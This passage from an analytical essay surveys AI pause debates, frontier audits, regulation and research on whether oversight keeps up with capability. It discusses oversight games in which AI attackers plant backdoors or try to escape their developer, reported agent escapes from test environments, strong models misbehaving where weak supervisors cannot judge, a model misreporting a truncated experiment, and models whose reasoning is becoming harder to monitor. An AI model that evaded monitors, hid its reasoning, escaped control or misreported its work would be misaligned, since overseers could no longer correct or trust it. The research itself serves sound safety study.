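Opponents of restraint reply that some rival will always continue and overtake the careful developers. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously and quantifies it using an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped advancing, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth in about four and a half.

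A pause would probably lower that rate, because research on algorithms also needs a lot of computing power. The best chips depend on a few irreplaceable companies, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and large data centres are hard to hide. Carlsmith therefore thinks a large coalition of countries could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years. Policing research on algorithms would be far harder, because governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening to be sure that nobody was improving algorithms in secret.

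To a country that is behind in AI, calls for restraint can look like a trick. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI must not frighten us", 2026), a Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, argues that such a country will never catch up if it slows down. It says outside audits and mandatory standards would write the current ranking of companies into law. It also accuses Pachocki of wanting everyone to slow down while insisting that OpenAI stay in front, and predicts that only the second part will happen.

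That is a good objection to freezing everyone in place, but it is weaker against a standard that a follower can meet on the same terms as the leader. The commentary also argues that China should lead in interpretability and verifiable AI, which a company would need to meet that standard.

Bengio rejects the argument from rivals altogether, because he thinks no company, and neither the United States nor China, is prepared to build such AI safely. If he is right, and the risk of extinction is 95% whoever wins, then in the table above A scores 5 by racing alone and 2 by letting B race alone. Winning is worth almost nothing compared with the 63 that each gets if both wait. Someone who puts the risk at 5% will reach the opposite conclusion from the same table, so much of the disagreement about China is about how hard alignment is.

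### Defence, research and the cost of delay

Restraint would also delay the AI that defenders need against attacks by other AI. Pachocki considers this need the best reason for speed. And restraint could deprive alignment researchers of the models they study and increasingly work with. Carlsmith considers alignment research the main reason to gain time, and doubts that human researchers are fast enough, or that there are enough of them, to do it alone. A halt that banned the use of strong models would waste much of the time it gained. A restriction could allow their use for safety work under close supervision, though the resulting discoveries may also increase capability.

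Delay also postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence. Carlsmith weighs this using a 0.75% yearly chance that an average person dies and a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

Suppose that the risk starts at 20%, and that successive years of research lower it to 15%, 13%, 12.5% and 12.45%. Someone who counts only the lives of people now living should stop waiting after two years, because the third year lowers the risk by half a point, less than the 0.75 points lost by waiting. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation should wait three years. Further waiting would then hardly lower the risk, so both would go ahead even though it is still above 12%.

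Bengio holds that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Carlsmith warns against absolute standards like this because waiting for certainty leaves the world exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Weighing the benefits and harms of one more year seems to me a better rule for ending a pause than demanding zero risk.

 Its weakness is that nobody can yet measure the risk to within a few percentage points, let alone measure how fast it is falling.

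Carlsmith worries most that international restraint might concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve a model without controlling it, just as an aviation authority approves planes without building them. Rival countries have no neutral regulator. If the United States had to show an international body how its next model worked, it would expect the details to reach China, and China would expect its own details to reach the United States. Countries could share everything, but the leader would lose its lead. They could also merge their projects or let the strongest country impose the rules, but either would put enormous power in very few hands. A few years of restraint could be worth some of that danger, but a plan that depends on one country's military dominance may be no safer than the AI race.

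### Audits with graded levels of assurance

A safety standard is only as reliable as the checks on whether developers meet it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit can rule out.

| Level | What auditors get | What they can find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
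| 2, moderate | Months of access to internal documents, staff and samples of training logs | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
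| 4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2, as a near-term goal, for those closest to the state of the art. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They thought that with heavy investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

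Audits are affordable, since a $1 million audit would add 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. The obstacle is that a rival can trust a company only if an audit rules out secret training, which only the top two levels can do. A level 2 audit could show a regulator that a cooperative company follows its own rules, but it could not reassure a rival that expects the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think that checking an agreement between the United States and China may ultimately take level 4.

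Audit findings go out of date, sometimes within days, as companies change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and recommend urgently looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

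### Conditions that could stop a project

An audit slows development or deployment only if a bad result has consequences. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain both in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Bodkin and colleagues give a detailed example in their proposal for comprehension audits.

Auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe, and spend perhaps ninety minutes questioning the people responsible. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. For every important aspect, at least one person would have to show that they really understood it when the team approved the work, not just by the time of the audit. After a failure, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work, including releases for internal use. A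 unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues contrast comprehension audits with other ways to set the pace of development, such as capability checkpoints, caps on the computing power a company may spend on capability research, and a compulsory delay before a new model may help with AI research. Those measures limit what goes into development or what comes out, while a comprehension audit ties the pace to what people understand. A company could still go fast if its staff could keep up.

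That is attractive, but it deals mainly with the volume of AI-written work. A team could understand its training recipe perfectly and still not know what the resulting model will do, which the audits explicitly don't require staff to explain. The audits would work best alongside tests of the model itself.

Published reports on architecture would cover part of that gap. Redwood Research's proposed reports would state how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down. The simplified model with 100 layers has to write at least nine intermediate results during a 1,000-step calculation. If a new design ran the text through the same layers four times before each word, the model could do 400 steps in a row without writing anything down and would need to write only two results. Supervisors would learn this from the report before they came to depend on the model's written reasoning.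 A regulator could also limit the number of unwritten steps, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's "all else equal" sets no limit.

Any of these rules would have to cover unreleased models. Bodkin and colleagues note that companies use new models internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved such models. A rule that applied only at release would take effect after much of the danger had arisen, and after the model had helped to build its successor.

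### How far METR could see into Anthropic

METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic shows that an outside reviewer can work with a company's internal data without a legal right of access. The review lasted 11 weeks, and in length and access it was closer to level 2 than level 1. However, it covered the speed of AI research, not the company's safety as a whole.

In its review, METR estimated the pace of progress and concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

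But Anthropic also decided what everyone else could see. It said it redacted heavily because the details could help other developers go faster. Someone who wants to hold capability back can't easily dismiss that reason, since a full account of how to speed up AI research would make the race worse. Still, the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main point.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A second group with the authority to act could then check the evidence without revealing it to competitors. METR could correct Anthropic's account of its progress but had no authority to make the company slow down.

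### Commitments and laws in December 2026

In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

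The administration also has a framework for frontier models that works much like a licence. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out in October that the government had not published it and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. A company's rivals can't be confident that a secret standard will restrain the company, even if it does.

Congress has not passed any of the three major proposals before it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from 4 December, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals include Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

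The SAFE AI Act comes closest to tying the pace of AI development to supervision. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and place evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, addressing the kind of gap that worries Rossini. But it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, each chip will by then do nearly five times as much work as it does today.

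Bengio doubts that enough regulation will come in time, even though the companies are asking for it. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that if Congress doesn't act, the states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. A state could impose a bar on companies within its jurisdiction, but could do little about a developer abroad.

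According to The Next Web, the European Commission has had binding powers since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may soon test those powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could keep a model off the European market but could do little about one that its developer was still testing.

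## Whether supervision can keep up with capability

Any rule that holds a model back until people can supervise it assumes that supervision can catch up. Leike's plan for automated alignment research similarly assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. This is plausible when the supervisor and the system are about equally capable, but less clear once the system is far more capable than the supervisor.

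### Rating the two sides

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether supervision can keep up with capability by having language models play games against each other. In each game, a supervisor, typically a weaker model, tries to stop an attacker from misbehaving.

They scored the games with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings determines how often each should win:

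P(supervisor wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − S) / 400))

A is the attacker's rating and S is the supervisor's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. If the supervisor's rating is 400 points lower, its chance is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 800 points lower, its chance is about 1%.

The researchers gave each model one rating as an attacker and another as a supervisor, fitted to the results between all pairs of models. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. This measure is imperfect because people may prefer a pleasant answer to a clever one.

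Engels and colleagues first tried the method on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Below a certain level of general ability, the models all played about equally badly. Above it they improved steadily, until they found the winning numbers and extra ability stopped helping. The researchers expected supervision to follow the same pattern, and then tested this in four games that are closer to real oversight.

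| Game | The supervisor's job | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a sixth player who is secretly killing them | Both sides improve, supervisors faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
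| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping its developer in a role-played crisis | Monitors improve, attackers stay level | 9.4% |

These success rates are estimates from fitted lines, so they may be less alarming than they look. The fourteen models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so no pair had a 400-point gap. Debate has the highest success rate, but that figure is the least impressive because a judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin.

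The Backdoor Code estimate seems especially unreliable. In the games the models played, even the strongest attackers didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest reviewers. More capable attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors written by stronger models were no more likely to fool the reviewer. Attackers can't improve this way once all their backdoors work, so extrapolating in a straight line probably exaggerates the danger from stronger attackers. On the other hand, these backdoors were often obvious to people, and a real attacker could spread one across several files.

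The wargames depended on a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the wargames, it introduced the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, who seems to come from a chatbot role-playing site. The results may reflect Gemini's tendencies as a narrator as much as the players' skill. In all four games, the attackers were following a prompt and had not been trained to deceive.

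How quickly each side improves matters more in the long run than any of these percentages. "Checking is easier than doing" means that a supervisor usually beats an attacker of the same general ability. Suppose the supervisor starts with a 400-point advantage in such a match and so wins 91% of the time. If 100 points of general ability add 100 points to a model's skill as an attacker but only 60 to its skill as a supervisor, the advantage shrinks by 40 points for every 100 points of progress. It is gone after 1,000 points, even if the supervisor has always been as capable as the system it supervises.

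In three of the four games, supervisors gained more from general ability than attackers did, which is encouraging. Backdoor Code, the game most like checking the refund agent's work, was the exception.

### Supervision in stages

If a gap is too wide to supervise directly, developers could try to cross it in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, and if that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Supporters of raising capability first are hoping for this gradual approach, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight.

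In the simplest version, one point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill on either side. If G is the total gap, V is the supervisor's advantage over an equally capable attacker, and n is the number of equal stages, then:

P(every stage succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − V) / 400))]^n

Suppose the gap is 800 points and the supervisor's advantage is 400. Direct supervision then leaves the supervisor 400 points behind.

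| Stages | General gap at each stage | Supervisor's net position | Success at each stage | Success at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 400 behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | Level | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 267 | 133 ahead | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 200 | 200 ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 300 ahead | 85% | 27% |

Splitting the work into two stages raises the chance of success from 9% to 25%. Four stages work best, but supervision still fails two-thirds of the time. Adding more stages lowers the chance of success, because each stage is another chance to lose, and even a supervisor with a 400-point advantage loses to an equally capable opponent 9% of the time.

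Better checks would help much more than additional stages. If the supervisor's advantage were 800 points instead of 400, the highest achievable success rate would rise from 33% to 88%. If the attacker had the advantage, splitting supervision into stages would lower the success rate. With the supervisor at a 100-point disadvantage and the same 800-point capability gap, direct supervision succeeds about 0.6% of the time and two-stage supervision about 0.3%.

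The formula assumes that the stages are independent. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) looks at a related problem, in which developers build training labels from the predictions of several components, and shows that the combined error is smallest when the components fail on the same problems and largest when they fail on different ones. By the same arithmetic, four stages that each succeed 76% of the time could all succeed together between 4% and 76% of the time. Related models probably fail on many of the same problems, which would put the result nearer the top of that range, but nobody has measured this for real stages of supervision.

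The formula also treats the stronger model as trustworthy once the supervisor wins a game. In practice, a supervisor that catches one backdoor still has to judge what the model will do next time. In another respect the formula may be too pessimistic, since it counts any failure as final, while people could sometimes discover a failure and retrain the model.

Even with these caveats, supervision would need far better odds than any in the table if failure could mean permanent loss of control. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators want the chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000 per year. To make failure across the 800-point gap that unlikely, the supervisor would need an advantage of a little over 2,000 points, enough to lose to an equally capable opponent less than once in 100,000 games. Developers would also have to repeat the process for later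 models. If each generation carried a 10% chance of permanent loss of control and a new one arrived every six months, the chance of still being in control would fall to 50% in a little over three years.

### Weaker overseers in later work

Later research has used the framework but has not established how far the curves extend. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between unequally matched models, uses it to consider how the size of a mismatch affects the chance that oversight fails. It also cites Yang and colleagues, who found that strong models trained by weak ones behaved well where the weak supervisor could judge them and misbehaved where it couldn't. This pattern became more pronounced as the capability gap grew.

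Overman and Bayati report a more hopeful result from May 2026. They used weaker overseers to constrain a stronger agent that was deliberately trying to cause harm, on a modified version of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. The overseers, which can be small models or simple programs, score each action and also a cautious default, such as leaving the decision to a person. The penalty D is the total difference between their scores for the action and for the default. The system then picks the action with the highest value of:

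U − λ × D

Here λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose merging the refund code has a usefulness of 10 and a penalty of 4, and asking a person has a usefulness of 2 and no penalty. With λ at 1, merging scores 6 and asking scores 2, so the system merges. With λ at 3, merging scores −2, so the system asks a person.

The method adjusts λ after every action. If the target is at most 5% harmful actions, λ rises 19 times as much after a harmful action as it falls after a harmless one, so the changes cancel out when one action in 20 is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In their experiments, the rates closely matched the targets.

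The proof doesn't require the overseers to understand the agent, so a wide capability gap doesn't invalidate it. It does require a safe default, and someone has to find out after each action whether it did harm. A double payment eventually shows up in the accounts, but a subtle flaw in safety research might never be found, in which case λ would keep falling. A guarantee about the long-run average is also of little use against a single irreversible disaster.

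### Checks that ability can't defeat

Some checks can stop even a very strong attacker, although under the Elo formula a strong enough one will beat any supervisor. Suppose an AI system multiplies two grids of numbers, each 10,000 by 10,000, which takes about a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method. A supervisor can check the answer by multiplying a random list of zeros and ones by the two original grids in turn, then multiplying the same list by the answer and seeing whether the results match. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, and its chance of passing 20 tests, each with a new random list, is less than one in a million. The 20 tests take about six billion multiplications in total. A more capable system can't improve a wrong answer's odds unless it can predict the lists.

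*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to a person reviewing a single model's answer. The person accepts the answer only if it passes certain checks, each of which has a limited chance of letting a false claim through, so the model's eloquence does not affect the decision. However, few everyday questions come with checks like these.

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. People have to trust the checker's core, which is small compared with many of the proofs it can check, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof or understand how anyone found it.

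Proof checkers were useful well before AI could do research mathematics. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on so much computation that, after years of work, the journal's referees were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then wrote a formal version, which proof checkers confirmed in 2014.

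AI has made this kind of checking much more important. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the episode, compared it to Deep Blue's chess match against Garry Kasparov. If a model writes a proof that Lean can check, people can accept a result that none of them could have found and that would take them years to review. The gap between the model's abilities and theirs can keep growing without making it easier for a false proof to pass, unless the model finds a bug in the checker.

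People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean. Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula can be true in Lean where a mathematician would call it meaningless. Someone who knows the field has to read the definitions. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, and the work doesn't grow as the proof gets longer.

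The same approach could cover part of the refund code. The company could ask for a proof that no customer receives more than they paid, but a program that never refunds anyone would also meet that requirement. A better requirement would be that every customer receives exactly what the company owes, but someone then has to define what it owes for late returns, damaged goods and changes in exchange rates. Even if an agent proved that its code meets all those definitions, the company might have left one out. For software, a lot of the supervision therefore moves from reading code to deciding what the code should do.

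### Understanding a result after checking it

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners who think that correct answers are not enough. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but object to AI companies treating such problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually teach. The signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that a flood of true-or-false results could damage the field.

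This is the familiar problem of a score that stops measuring what people wanted. Lean rejects false proofs, which makes the score almost impossible to cheat, but it doesn't check whether a proof contains an idea that anyone can use.

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) gives a more practical reason to care about understanding. Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask mathematicians or an AI system for it. For supervision, this means that people who only collect answers may lose the knowledge they need to state the right theorem, or the right requirement for the refund code.

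In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the declaration. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, much as they already do with difficult human work.

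That may well happen for the most important results. But interpretation takes people's time, so it can't keep pace with AI the way a proof checker can. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for judging how reliable AI-generated results are and for developing understanding. Its report, which Tao relays in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), also makes independent verification a priority.

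The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its submission rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the organisers' worry that AI lets people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. For the 2027 conference, authors must therefore put their names on their submissions, make them public and submit a video explaining the work.

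The video must last about 20 to 30 minutes, with an author visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the talk to reflect their own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video requirement resembles the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies, but it is a weaker test because authors can rehearse, nobody questions them, and reviewers don't have to watch.

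Even this much checking takes a lot of time. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its public list for 2027 contains 1,665 papers, even though it now allows at most five per author. At 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. That is manageable, but the time needed grows with every paper.

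### Grading ordinary work by hand

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the steps in agents' open-ended work often have no clear right answer. According to the paper, it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-level reward as ways to supervise agents in real use.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and analysing data. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand over the task. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision in every case.

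One failure shows why this work is hard to supervise. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly when it finishes would appear to answer only about 55% correctly if 22% of its runs were cut off. The result might look precise and plausible to someone who read only the report, but a reader who opened the records of the runs and knew what to look for could find the mistake in minutes.

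Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. The two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on it, but when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

Hand grading sometimes agrees with the index. The two models that tied at 65% in October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 166 and 164 on the index, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But the November result shows that the index can miss a difference that would matter a great deal to an employer. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

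AI judges would not have been a safe substitute for the human graders either. In the November test, models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that asked a model to choose between a report the model had written and one by an employee could therefore end up with the worse report.

Researchers worry most about models that are more capable than their supervisors, and Epoch's test doesn't involve much of that gap. Its staff are better than the models at the work they grade, so their grades are worth trusting. Even under these favourable conditions, the benchmark index missed a large difference and the models were biased judges. Once a model meets every standard on the list, the list can't measure further improvement or reveal new faults that Epoch's staff wouldn't recognise.

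### Where supervision keeps up

Supervision can keep up with capability when people can state exactly what they want and check the result with a tiny, fixed chance of error. Formal proofs meet both conditions, as do some large computations and the parts of a program that have precise requirements. In these cases, checking the work stays easier than doing it, no matter how far the system's capability exceeds that of its supervisors.

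For faults that are hard to find but obvious once found, such as a double refund, whether supervision keeps up depends on whether supervisors improve at searching faster than systems improve at hiding. The games suggest that this varies from task to task. Supervisors can also use strong models to search. I expect supervision to hold up reasonably well here while the capability gap is moderate, though the evidence doesn't show where it would fail.

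Open-ended research and design are the least promising areas for supervision. People can still judge this work where they know more than the models, but that takes expert time, and neither benchmarks nor AI judges have proved reliable replacements for experts. There is little reason to assume that checking this work will stay easier than doing it.

A better version of the games could settle much of this. Researchers could take real code changes and research reports whose faults are known to experts, including faults that models were trained to hide. They could give the same work to supervisors of very different ability, from small models and students to frontier models and specialists, and measure how quickly the detection rate falls as the gap in ability widens. The test should include sound work, so that a supervisor can't score well by rejecting everything. Researchers could also have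 each supervisor approve the next one, and test the assumption that the steps succeed independently by comparing how often the whole chain succeeds with the product of the separate success rates.

The pairs would need to cover a much wider range than 274 points, which is now easy because old models are still available and frontier models are far stronger. The hardest part would be establishing the right answers for work beyond the best human experts. Researchers could measure the curve directly up to that level and would still have to extrapolate beyond it, but from gaps they had observed.

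## Whether stronger models become harder to read

Supervisors can oversee a system further beyond their own abilities if they can read its reasoning. In late 2025 they mostly could, but within a year OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both reported that newer models were harder to monitor. Developers may be able to avoid this by changing the architecture, data or training if particular choices there are the cause, but if it is a by-product of capability, they can avoid it only by giving up some capability.

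### How researchers measure it

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests whether a monitor can answer questions about a model's work by reading a record of it. Its 13 evaluations fall into three types: intervention (did a planted hint affect the answer?), process (which theorem did the model use?) and outcome-property (did a refund agent cheat on its tests?).

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper, combines the results in a score called g-mean²:

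g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. If the refund agent cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100, a monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones has rates of 0.8 and 0.9. Its score is their product, 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags runs at random scores about 0.25 at best.

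The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor for its main results in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, so scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Intervention tests are also noisy, because a hint may change only a few answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data sets with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), along with a filter that makes these estimates less sensitive to noise.

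Researchers also measure chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well a model can control what appears in its written reasoning when told to. OpenAI's test contains over 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters. The score is the share of attempts in which the model follows the instruction. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't keep a bad plan out of its reasoning either, though these are different skills and a model could be good at only one of them.

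Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately and comparing its success with the time people need for the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes and reports that frontier models' horizons have doubled roughly every year since 2019.

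### A year of results

In December 2025, OpenAI found most frontier models fairly monitorable, but monitors did very badly on a task about whether a model was trying too hard to please its user. Reinforcement learning didn't seem to make models less monitorable. Over two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose at the start and then barely changed.

Model size looked more worrying. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks. At similar levels of capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

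Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% in March 2026 for controllability, meaning how well they followed instructions about their reasoning. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. Reinforcement learning cut one small open model's score more than tenfold.

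These results looked much less reassuring after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, and includes the following measurements from OpenAI and the AI Security Institute:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, measured by OpenAI on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
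| Controllability, measured by the institute | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for maths without written reasoning, measured by the institute | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The two tests measure very different levels of controllability, but both show a large increase. Recent models can also avoid detection more often in tests where they are instructed to.

Most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter reasoning. Astra often wrote little or nothing before it answered, so the monitor had less to read. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. But on two kinds of test, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it reasoned at length. In these tests, a change in its situation affected its answers, but its reasoning justified them on other grounds.

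A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the information they relied on. But quirks of the tests explain some of the improvement, and a monitor that saw everything still did worse with Astra at most lengths.

The institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than its predecessors' and contained more unclear phrases, though people could generally follow it. Outsiders usually see only summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing in the institute's long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

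The 30.9-minute figure may overstate Astra's horizon. It comes from mathematics competition problems, and the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of them in training.

A separate estimate covers more subjects but includes too few hard tasks to show where Astra starts to fail. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the short-answer results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary, harder benchmarks on which they assumed Astra would fail every task, and the estimate dropped to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy lowered it to about nine minutes. They judged 15 to 40 minutes to be the likely range, which agrees with the institute's figure but depends heavily on these assumptions.

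The raw scores show the change more clearly. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition maths problems and 1% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra solved 77% and 55%. The researchers used a new prompt for Astra, which helped somewhat, but Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Such a broad improvement would be hard to explain by contamination alone. If the institute's figures are roughly right, the horizon rose as much between two OpenAI models as Redwood's trend would have predicted over three years.

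In May 2026 the institute predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode unless someone intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that December that some of this erosion was happening "faster than we anticipated".

### The effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning

In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affect monitorability. It uses a model's ability to reason without writing and the controllability of its chain of thought as proxies for monitorability.

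For pretraining, the study looks at perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

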